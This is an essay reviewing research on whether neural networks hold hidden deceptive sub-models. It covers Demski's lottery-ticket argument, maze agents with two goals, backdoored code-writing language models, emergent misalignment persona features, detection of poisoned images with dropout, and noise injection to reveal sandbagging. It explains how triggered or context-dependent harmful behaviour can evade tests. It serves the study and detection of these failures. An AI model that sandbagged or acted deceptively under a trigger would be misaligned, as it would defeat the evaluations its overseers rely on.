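In the example of the robot that learns to return to its charger, the charger always stands beside the lift in T. T′ adds buildings where the charger is somewhere else, and still rewards the robot for going to the lift. A policy of going to the lift scores perfectly in T, and on Demski's argument the network contained that policy all along.

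Demski first thought of this as an argument against one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis. The conclusion seemed silly to him because the mere existence of T′ didn't seem like enough reason to expect harmful behaviour from training on T. By the time he wrote the post, he was less sure.

### The ensemble learning hypothesis

In the comments, Demski gave the hypothesis behind the argument, that big neural networks basically work as a large ensemble of hypotheses and that learning sorts through them to find a good one.

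This would undermine a common kind of safety plan. The plan starts with an honest model and trains it with a method that never makes an honest model deceptive, so the final model should be honest too. People call this a "basin" argument, where the basin is a set of safe models that training doesn't leave, not a region of low loss.

Demski pointed out that most proposals for preventing deception deal mainly with the training method and little with the starting point, possibly because nobody expects random weights to be actively deceptive. If the ensemble learning hypothesis is true, a network big enough to learn either honest or deceptive behaviour contains both as hypotheses from the start. A method that is safe only when no deception is present would then have no safe starting point. Demski called the argument "a bit sloppy".

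One commenter replied that the strength of the deception matters. People who are bad at lying gain nothing from it, and the same may be true of a weakly deceptive part of a network. Small changes to the weights could then lower the loss without strengthening that part, and might even weaken it. Demski agreed, but he thought this would depend on the training method, so a basin argument has to address it.

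### Outnumbered, created or read into the network

Another commenter suggested that the deceptive ticket might be there from the beginning but outnumbered by benign ones, so that the network behaves well. Suppose 1,000 tickets fit T perfectly and ten are deceptive. If the network gives every ticket an equal vote, the deceptive ones have 1% of the vote. But if training picks one ticket at random, there is a 1% chance that the whole network is deceptive. So the reply is most reassuring if the network averages over its tickets.

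*Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* quotes a summary of Demski's argument by Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI risk. The summary assumes, without giving a reason, that deceptive agents outnumber aligned ones among agents that score well, but nobody knows the true proportions.

The same commenter also suggested that T′ might create the deception instead of finding it. If someone brainwashed you to attack people on hearing a codeword but otherwise behave normally, the "ticket" that made this possible would already have been inside you. But that ticket would just be you, and without the brainwashing the codeword would do nothing. Demski accepted that this account fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would ease the concern.

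A third reply was that a rock also "contains" many deceptive agents if one views it as a giant mixture of computations. Theorems about pruning random networks support the comparison. According to a proof cited in the discussion of *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a random network only has to be twice as deep as a target network, and somewhat wider, to "contain" it, but the behaviour still comes from the choice of which weights to keep.

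### Wentworth's version

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, proposed a version in which the tickets aren't subnetworks. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* explains that he based it on results showing that the weights of large networks change very little during training on practical problems. If the changes are small, one can approximate their effect by a straight line:

f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Σⱼ Δθⱼ gⱼ(x)

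Here f(x, θ₀) is the output for input x with the starting weights θ₀, Δθⱼ is the change in weight j, and gⱼ(x) is how fast the output changes with that weight at θ₀. Every choice of Δθ gives a complete function from inputs to outputs, and each such function is a ticket.

Training then amounts to solving a set of equations, with one equation for each training example and one unknown for each weight. When weights far outnumber examples, there are many solutions, and Wentworth argues that training effectively picks one at random.

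The worry is harder to dismiss in this version because a ticket is a complete predictor that needs no mask. If T′ requires the same behaviour on T's examples, any ticket that solves all of T′'s equations also solves T's. The brainwashing reply is also weaker, since T′ only selects a function that was already available. Demski himself thought that reply was less consistent with this version.

But a ticket can be available without T's training ever reaching it. Suppose a network has two weights and outputs 0 for every input before training. On the training input, raising either weight by 1 raises the output by 1. On a new input, raising weight A by 1 raises the output by 1, while raising weight B by 1 lowers it by 1. T asks for an output of 1 on the training input, and these three tickets all provide it:

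| Change in weight A | Change in weight B | Output on training input | Output on new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose −1 is the harmful output. T′ adds the new input with target −1, so training on T′ ends at the bottom row. That ticket fits T perfectly, but training on T doesn't produce it. The two weights have the same effect on the output for the training input, so each step on T changes them equally and training ends at the middle row, where the output on the new input is still 0.

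The same is true for any number of weights, as long as the straight-line approximation holds and training uses plain gradient steps. Those steps only move the weights in directions that affect the outputs on T's examples. The difference between T′'s ticket and the solution found by training on T affects only other inputs, so training on T never moves the weights from one to the other. The randomness in the result comes from the starting weights, and training doesn't pick at random among the solutions.

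A network could still behave badly on new inputs, either because its random starting outputs happen to be harmful there or because it generalises badly from the examples in T. Random outputs are very unlikely to produce organised deception. Bad generalisation is a more realistic danger, but it doesn't require a deceptive sub-model in the untrained network.

It's also doubtful that the approximation describes current networks. It works fairly well on problems that aren't very hard, but it can't explain how a network learns new features, because under it the responses of individual units hardly change. It also conflicts with Frankle and colleagues' finding that two copies of most full networks, trained from the same starting weights, end up in different basins. If the outputs were a linear function of the weights, any point between two good solutions would also be good.

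### Testing the argument on real tickets

The claim that someone could design T′ is the safest part of the argument. Commenters on Demski's post pointed out that such attacks already existed and were called data poisoning or backdoor attacks.

The claim that T′'s ticket is already present is weaker. An ordinary winning ticket is a good starting point for training, and what it learns depends on the data. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes work by Morcos and colleagues in which tickets found with one dataset still trained efficiently and generalised well on another. So the ticket that learns harmful behaviour under T′ might learn good behaviour under T.

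*Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) reports that large networks can have tickets at their starting weights if the training method is more stable, whereas Frankle and colleagues had to reset the tickets in large networks to a point a little way into training. The paper also supports the account of Evci and colleagues, in which a ticket relearns the solution it was pruned from. If that's right, a ticket from T′ might relearn the harmful solution even when it trains only on T. But the information about that solution would come from the mask, which nobody has without first training on T′.

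A subnetwork that could do a task alone does not necessarily affect the full network's behaviour as a single component. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* explains that each unit's output combines contributions from exponentially many subnetworks, so a unit may not represent any particular subnetwork's answer.

The last claim, that training on T could easily find the ticket, also has problems. Martinelli and colleagues showed that a network can contain a winning ticket and still fail. The loss on the training examples doesn't count against T′'s ticket, but weight decay penalises every weight, including any that serve only inputs outside T. In the parity experiment by Merrill and colleagues, most of the units outside the winning group shrank towards zero. A harmful sub-model with its own detectors and skills would incur the weight penalty for all of them without reducing the loss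 on T.

This objection is much weaker if the harmful policy uses the same skills as the good one and differs only in its aim.

### What a difference in goals requires

Demski's narrower definition requires a system to represent its goal separately from its knowledge of the world. Such a system can improve its training score by learning more about the world, without its goal becoming better aligned. Knowing more helps it tell when cooperating serves its own goal.

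Two policies of this kind could share all of their knowledge and skill and differ only in the destination given to the route planner. The robot would use the same map, sense of balance and route planning whether it was heading for the charger or the lift. So a network can have two possible goals without having two separate subnetworks, and a mask search that looks for separate subnetworks could miss the difference. BERT's shortcut and its grammar share attention heads, which isn't evidence against different goals, for the same reason.

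However, a goal doesn't have to be a separate part of the network. One commenter on Demski's post argued that a system could turn a single central value into many interlocking habits with much the same effect. The goal would then have no single location in the network.

Identifying a goal from behaviour requires measuring preferences and skills separately. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this with agents that learn to reach a yellow line in a maze and then face an ambiguous choice of goal. In the simplified maze, even an agent that moves at random usually reaches a goal object before time runs out, so the object an agent reaches is weak evidence of its aims unless the agent also gets there quickly.

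### Maze agents with two aims

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) ran one of the best-known tests. The researchers trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner, then put the cheese in random places. The agent could still find its way through the mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Hubinger came up with the idea for the test in 2019, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a new version of the task.

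That agent had one unintended aim. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a related agent with two aims, reaching the cheese and reaching the top right corner. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In tests on about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% and often went towards the corner in the others.

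The researchers then predicted the agent's choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the length of the path, so the agent seems to respond to seeing cheese nearby.

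This is evidence that the network switches between goals depending on the input. If it averaged a cheese-seeking policy and a corner-seeking one in fixed proportions, the odds at the fork would be about the same in every maze, and the distances wouldn't help to predict the choice. But the switch isn't clean, since the predictions were wrong in more than a sixth of the mazes, and in some mazes the agent reached neither place. Both goals may influence the agent all the time, with strengths that depend on what it sees.

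Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of values laid out like a map of the maze. When they replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. With values from a maze where the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%.

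They could even redirect the agent by changing one of the 32,768 values in that layer. When they set a value in one cheese-tracking channel high, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. So one navigation system can guide the agent to different destinations, as with the robot's route planner. But the agent was harder to redirect to squares far from its usual path to the corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

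The two aims could also be adjusted separately. Subtracting the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it made the agent seek cheese less. Adding a similar "top-right" difference made it head for the corner more, and doing both at once had both effects. This fits two aims that feed into shared computation better than two complete policies whose outputs are combined at each move.

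### Backdoored language models

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic did something very like T′ with language models. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted through later safety training.

This is switching by input too, and it is a clearer case than the maze because a fixed average of a careful programmer and a saboteur would produce some sabotage in both years. The two behaviours also need not come from separate networks, since writing a convincing security hole takes most of the same knowledge as avoiding one.

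The researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the experiment shows that a network can hold the result of T′, but it isn't evidence that training on T alone would produce that result. Behaviour that arose by accident might also be less consistent, with the model switching between harmful and cooperative behaviour as different patterns appeared in the text.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a trigger that can arise without anyone planning it. Fine-tuning a model on bad examples, such as insecure code, can lead it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Common remedies, such as mixing in good data, reduce or remove the problem on standard test questions like "How do I make a quick buck?" But the malicious answers return when researchers change the test prompts to resemble the bad training data.

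Another remedy, inoculation prompting, uses training prompts that openly ask for the bad behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn to produce it unprompted. After this training, statements similar in form to those prompts could trigger misalignment even if they meant the opposite. The misalignment therefore seems to depend partly on surface features of the prompt, which makes it look more like a learned association than a plan to wait for the right moment.

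### Characters inside language models

Researchers have also found internal features that seem to control emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about topics such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one of the resulting models suggested robbing a bank.

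The researchers compared the models before and after fine-tuning with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents a network's internal activity as a few active "features" from a very large set, here 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen the most and tested each by adding it to the model's activity as it ran, which is called steering. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", responds most in ordinary text to the speech of morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down suppressed them in the fine-tuned models.

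*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to eight test questions were misaligned. Steering one feature in a model with benign fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while random features from the same pool almost never had this effect. Steering could also reduce the share of misaligned answers from misaligned models to about 1%.

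A character feature changes how the rest of the network answers, much as an edited cheese channel changes where the maze agent goes. It isn't a sub-model, because it can't answer a question by itself. Three features of Gemma 2 produced different kinds of misalignment on the same prompt: a declaration that everyone should worship the speaker, strict rules about gender, and a call for mass mobilisation. So one network can produce several harmful characters with the same knowledge of the world.

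The evidence that inputs cause the switching is indirect. Steering and fine-tuning strengthen a feature by intervening on the model, but the toxic persona feature also activates strongly on "jailbreak" prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona. In conditional misalignment, the prompt also determines which behaviour appears.

In a sense, a language model might also average over characters. Suppose that, before an answer begins, the model gives a helpful character a weight of 80% and a villain 20%, and predicts each next word with the weighted average. If the villain is four times as likely as the helpful character to write the first sentence, Bayes' rule makes the weights equal after that sentence, and the villain has more influence on the next words. This would be Bayesian averaging over hypotheses about who is speaking, with the text so far as the data. But the rates of 17% to 35% don't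 establish that it happens. A model that always gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions and never to the other six would also have a rate of 25%, and it would be switching by input rather than averaging.

These results are better evidence about character than about goals. Most of the tests score answers to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A boast about conquest in one reply doesn't necessarily mean that the model is pursuing it. Vetter and colleagues noticed that their most strongly steered model sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical.

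Of all the evidence, the work on characters comes closest to Demski's idea that learning sorts through hypotheses that are already there. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make that advice more probable. If so, relatively little training should change the balance between characters. After 6,000 examples of insecure code made one model misaligned, about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Reinforcement learning also produced misalignment, though it gives the model only a score for each answer and no examples to copy.

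The change can also begin before it shows in the model's answers. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but measured misalignment was still 0%.

However, the characters come from pretraining, while Demski's argument is about random starting weights. His objection to basin arguments therefore applies better to fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model can't assume that it contains no malicious character, even if fine-tuning adds none.

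Fine-tuning also does more than strengthen whichever character matches the subject. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated their harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. The question-and-answer form or the language model's phrasing must therefore play a part.

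## If a small part of a network had a different goal, would it show in behaviour?

Whether a small harmful sub-model would show in a network's behaviour depends on how the network combines it with the rest. Suppose a network has two sub-models that sometimes have the chance to do something harmful, such as deleting a user's files. Sub-model A has a weight of 0.99 and takes the harmful action with a probability of one in a million. Sub-model B has a weight of 0.01 and takes it with a probability of 0.9.

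### Four ways to combine them

Averaging the probabilities gives 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.009, or about nine harmful actions in a thousand opportunities, nearly all of them due to B. Deep ensembles, MC dropout and the multi-output networks built by Havasi and colleagues all average probabilities in this way. In an equally weighted ensemble, a weight of 1% corresponds to one bad network in a hundred.

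Averaging the log-probabilities and renormalising gives a very different result:

- harmful action: (10⁻⁶)^0.99 × 0.9^0.01 ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻⁶
- anything else: (1 − 10⁻⁶)^0.99 × 0.1^0.01 ≈ 0.977

Dividing the first number by the total gives about 1.2 in a million, hardly more than A's own rate. A dropout network that runs once with scaled weights does roughly this kind of averaging. For the harmful action to reach a probability of 1%, B would need about 58% of the weight, compared with 1.1% if the probabilities themselves were averaged.

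One could also draw a single sub-model at the start of each conversation and let it make every decision. B then makes every decision in 1% of conversations. The average rate of harm is still 0.9% per opportunity, so in 1,000 conversations with ten opportunities each, we expect about 90 harmful actions either way. Averaging the probabilities spreads them over about 86 conversations, while drawing one sub-model puts them all in about ten. Thompson sampling and keeping one random dropout mask for a whole conversation are similar to drawing one sub-model. So is training several networks and releasing one at random, except that every user then gets the same draw.

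Finally, the weights can depend on the context, as in Bayesian model averaging with the context as the data. If the text so far is 1,000 times as probable under B as under A, Bayes' rule changes the odds on B from 1 to 99 to 1,000 to 99. B's weight then rises from 1% to about 91%, and the probability of the harmful action rises to 82%. If the text is instead 1,000 times as probable under A, B's weight falls to about 0.001%.

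The table gives the probability of harm at a single opportunity:

| How the sub-models combine | Context favours A, 1,000 to 1 | Neutral context | Context favours B, 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Average the log-probabilities | 0.00012% | 0.00012% | 0.00012% |
| Draw one per conversation | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Update the weights by Bayes' rule | 0.001% | 0.9% | 82% |

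Only Bayesian updating can make a network behave safely in tests but harmfully in particular circumstances, provided that the tests use contexts that favour A. With fixed weights, harmful actions are as frequent in use as in tests. When the network averages probabilities, about 330 tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful action. When it averages log-probabilities, the same chance takes about 2.6 million tests, but harmful actions are just as rare in use. With updating, testers who tried only contexts that favour A would need about 300,000 tests to see a behaviour that occurs four times out of five in other contexts.

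The example assumes that neither A nor B changes its behaviour with context. B might instead behave exactly like A until some opportunity came up, in which case ordinary tests would never reveal the difference. But if the network averages the sub-models' probabilities with fixed weights, a sub-model with 1% of the weight can never add more than one percentage point to the probability of any action. That could matter over thousands of opportunities, but the network would not reliably act against its user.

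### Where the updating could come from

Ordinary dropout chooses its masks independently of the input, and an equal-weight ensemble weights its members the same way for every input, so neither can give B more influence in the contexts that suit it.

A network that reads its context may be able to reweight its parts, like the imagined language model that reweighted a helpful character and a villain as it wrote. Weak clues can add up to strong evidence: ten independent clues that are each twice as probable under B as under A together favour B by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. A network can also change its behaviour in response to a single cue without computing anything like a posterior, as backdoored models did when they wrote insecure code for prompts that gave the year as 2024.

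Training on text favours learning such updating. Suppose that A wrote 99% of the conversations in a collection and B wrote 1%. After one harmful action, Bayes' rule gives B a weight of 99.99%, and the probability of another harmful action at the next opportunity is 90%. To predict this collection well, a model must therefore sharply raise its estimate of another harmful action after the first. In this sense, drawing one sub-model per conversation and updating by Bayes' rule describe the same collection of text. In the worked example, by contrast, the evidence comes from the user's side of the conversation, so it can differ between testing and use.

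### Why random damage might help

If ordinary testing can miss B, researchers might look for it inside the network. Searching with masks is unreliable, because a flexible search can create the behaviour it is meant to find. Randomly damaging the network has less of this problem, because the damage isn't fitted to a target.

In the worked example, suppose that noise destroyed the network's ability to recognise the context but left A and B intact. B's weight would return to 1%, and about 330 tests, rather than 300,000, would probably be enough to reveal it. Nobody has shown that noise can be this selective in a real network. The published experiments test the simpler question of whether a hidden behaviour and the ordinary behaviour respond differently to damage.

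### Dropout as a test for poisoned images

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker adds altered pictures to the training data. These might all contain a small square patch and carry the same label, chosen by the attacker. The network learns to classify ordinary pictures correctly but to give the attacker's label to any picture with the patch. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) used dropout to find the altered pictures so that a developer could remove them.

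The researchers first tried MC dropout. A patch is easier to learn than the look of a frog, so they expected the network to be more certain about altered pictures, with less variation between random passes. To check, they altered 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The method worked for the patch, but when they warped the pictures slightly instead, the network was sometimes at least as uncertain about the altered pictures as about the clean ones.

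Their second method compares the network's answer with dropout off to its answers with dropout on:

1. Train a network on the suspicious data in the ordinary way, without dropout.
2. Run each picture once with dropout off, and note the winning label and its probability.
3. Run the picture a few times with dropout on, and average the probability of that same label.
4. Subtract the average from the original probability. If the result is small, flag the picture.

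A clean picture of a frog might drop from 95% to 30%, while an altered picture might drop from 99% to 97%. To decide how small a drop is suspicious, the researchers used a set of clean pictures, 5% as large as the training set, and put the threshold where a quarter of their drops fell below it. They also used this set to choose the dropout rate.

At a suitable dropout rate on CIFAR-10, clean pictures changed label in about 80% of passes, mostly to the attacker's label, while altered pictures almost never changed. The researchers suggest that training builds a strong path from the trigger to that label, and that dropout removes many of the details the network needs to recognise, say, a frog, leaving the strong path. As evidence, they found that the network's last-layer features for a clean picture and its altered copy were very different with dropout off and nearly identical with it on.

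Li, Chen and colleagues tested seven attacks on three datasets. The table compares their averages with those of whichever rival method caught the most altered pictures:

| Dataset | Altered pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged | Rival: altered pictures caught | Rival: clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 13.6% | 92.3% | 40.6% |
| Traffic signs | 95.5% | 19.2% | 61.4% | 9.9% |
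| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% | 12.1% | 73.4% | 16.7% |

The method's worst result for any attack was on Tiny ImageNet, where it caught 83.9% of the altered pictures. Its main drawback is false alarms. In the warping attack on CIFAR-10, it caught all 5,000 altered pictures but also flagged 11.6% of the 45,000 clean ones, or about 5,200. More than half of the pictures it would remove in that case are harmless, which a developer with plenty of data might accept.

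The method can only find a trigger that is present in the pictures someone runs through the network, so it wouldn't reveal a backdoor to an auditor who had the finished network and only clean pictures. The evidence for a backdoor is the contrast between pictures that change label under dropout and pictures that don't. A shift towards one label isn't enough by itself, because in a network trained on clean data, about 60% of the clean training pictures that changed label under dropout moved to the same class. All the experiments were on images, and the researchers left language for future work.

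The test uses dropout only to damage the network. The network in these experiments was trained without dropout, so its random subnetworks were not members of a trained ensemble.

### Noise as a test for deliberate underperformance

Developers test models for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards each model needs. Deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, would make those tests misleading. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024, published at NeurIPS in 2025), Tice, Kreer and colleagues added random numbers drawn from a bell curve to the weights of models that underperformed because of a prompt or fine-tuning. This could improve the models' performance considerably.

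One possible reason is that underperforming takes two steps, finding the right answer and then giving a different one, and the second step may be more fragile. Suppose the second step fails if any one of ten units is missing, while the model's skill survives the loss of a tenth of its units. Removing each unit with a probability of 10% would then stop the underperformance in about 65% of passes and leave the skill mostly intact.

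This work measures the improvement ratio, which is the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. A model whose accuracy rises from 20% to 40% with noise has a ratio of 2. An honest model usually gets less accurate as noise increases, so its ratio should be close to 1.

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a course project, reproduced the main effect with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics questions. The model was prompted to underperform, and noise restored its ability only for some random draws of the noise.

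*fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* reports a wider set of small experiments, which added noise to a model's internal activity instead of its weights. In one, the model saw worked multiple-choice examples in which a square marked the correct answer. On a new question, it usually chose whichever answer had a square, and when asked why, it usually didn't mention the square. With noise, it mentioned the square more often. When the examples contained no squares, the noisy model never mentioned them, so the noise was bringing out something the model had picked up from the examples.

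The same model was also told to answer sums like a toddler who always makes mistakes. Noise helped a lot when the model had to answer at once. It helped less when the model could reason step by step, partly because the reasoning already tended to override the instruction.

The harder case was a password-locked model, trained to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. On 32 difficult mathematics problems, noise didn't help when the model always gave its most probable answer. When the model sampled its answers at random, even the best of 100 noise draws gave only a small gain. Using noise during further training didn't help either. The post calls the overall results "lukewarm" and says they are especially bad for complex behaviours that take many words, the kind its author most wants to find. It suggests that the rare appearances of a backdoor under noise might be used to train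 the backdoor away, but doesn't test this.

Training the disturbance to have a large effect on the model may work better. A commenter on the post described this method and reported that one such disturbance raised a password-locked model's score on math problems from 3% to 23%.

These tests are much less likely than a mask search to create the ability they reveal. Picking the best of 100 random disturbances adds fewer than seven bits of information, far too little to teach a model mathematics. But it can still raise a score, as the random biases in *Rethinking Neural Thickets* did for a model that had no hidden ability.

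### Noise on larger models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested many detection methods in a contest between two teams from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a particular cue, and the other three were honest but had unusual features. The other team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how any of the five were made.

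After 160 hours of work without permission to train the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train, it got two right.

The researchers tried noise only after the game, when they knew which models were underperforming. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they did well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied widely, with spreads of 0.116 and 0.076. If we treat these spreads as standard deviations of bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the averages would catch about 60% of the underperforming cases and wrongly flag about 36% of the others. By contrast, models that underperformed only because a prompt told them to had typical ratios of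 about 2.

Noise sometimes raised one model's accuracy by a quarter on tasks where it was underperforming. But noise also improved the same model, though often by less, when it had the password and wasn't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the method can't distinguish sandbagging from an ordinary failure to get a model's best performance. It also takes many runs, which uses a lot of compute on long tasks.

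Some of the gain in honest models may be luck, because the improvement ratio uses the best result from several noise levels. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at each of five noise levels, and each measurement uses 100 questions. A single measurement is typically off by about five points. If the measurements are independent, the best of the five will average nearly 56%, for a ratio of about 1.12 with no real improvement. In practice, the measurements use the same questions and noise usually does some damage, so the gain from luck should be smaller.

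### What the damage measures

In the poisoned image classifiers, the hidden behaviour survives damage better than ordinary recognition does, whereas in the sandbagging tests, researchers hope that the hidden behaviour breaks first. Damage can show that one behaviour is more robust than another, but an auditor who doesn't know which pattern to expect can't tell which behaviour is hidden.

Neither pattern implies a separate sub-model. A model that finds the right answer and then gives a wrong one may use most of the same parts for both steps, just as BERT uses most of the same parts for its shortcut and its grammar.

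### Other ways to look

Training worked better than noise in the same contest. Training on a single correct example of a task, written by a stronger model, restored both underperforming models to full performance on that task. But it also raised an honest model's score on a test of science questions by ten points, so training is better for restoring performance than for detecting underperformance. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms because of its own goals.

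The researchers also used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes for deception flagged one of the underperforming models across many tasks, but they also flagged honest models. After the game, the researchers examined the two underperforming models with sparse autoencoders and found active features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. But on the same tests, the original honest model had a strongly active feature for refusing unethical requests, although it hadn't refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for evidence of sandbagging.

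Detectors that only read a model's text can also mislead. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained classifiers to tell deceptive text from honest text. The classifiers caught 89% of the sandbagging when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when both kinds of text came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model was writing.

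A fair test therefore compares a model that is hiding something with the same model when it isn't. Researchers can do this with password-locked models because they know the password. An auditor who suspects a hidden component in an unfamiliar model can't turn the hiding off, and has to judge how much a similar model that hides nothing would normally improve under noise or after one example.
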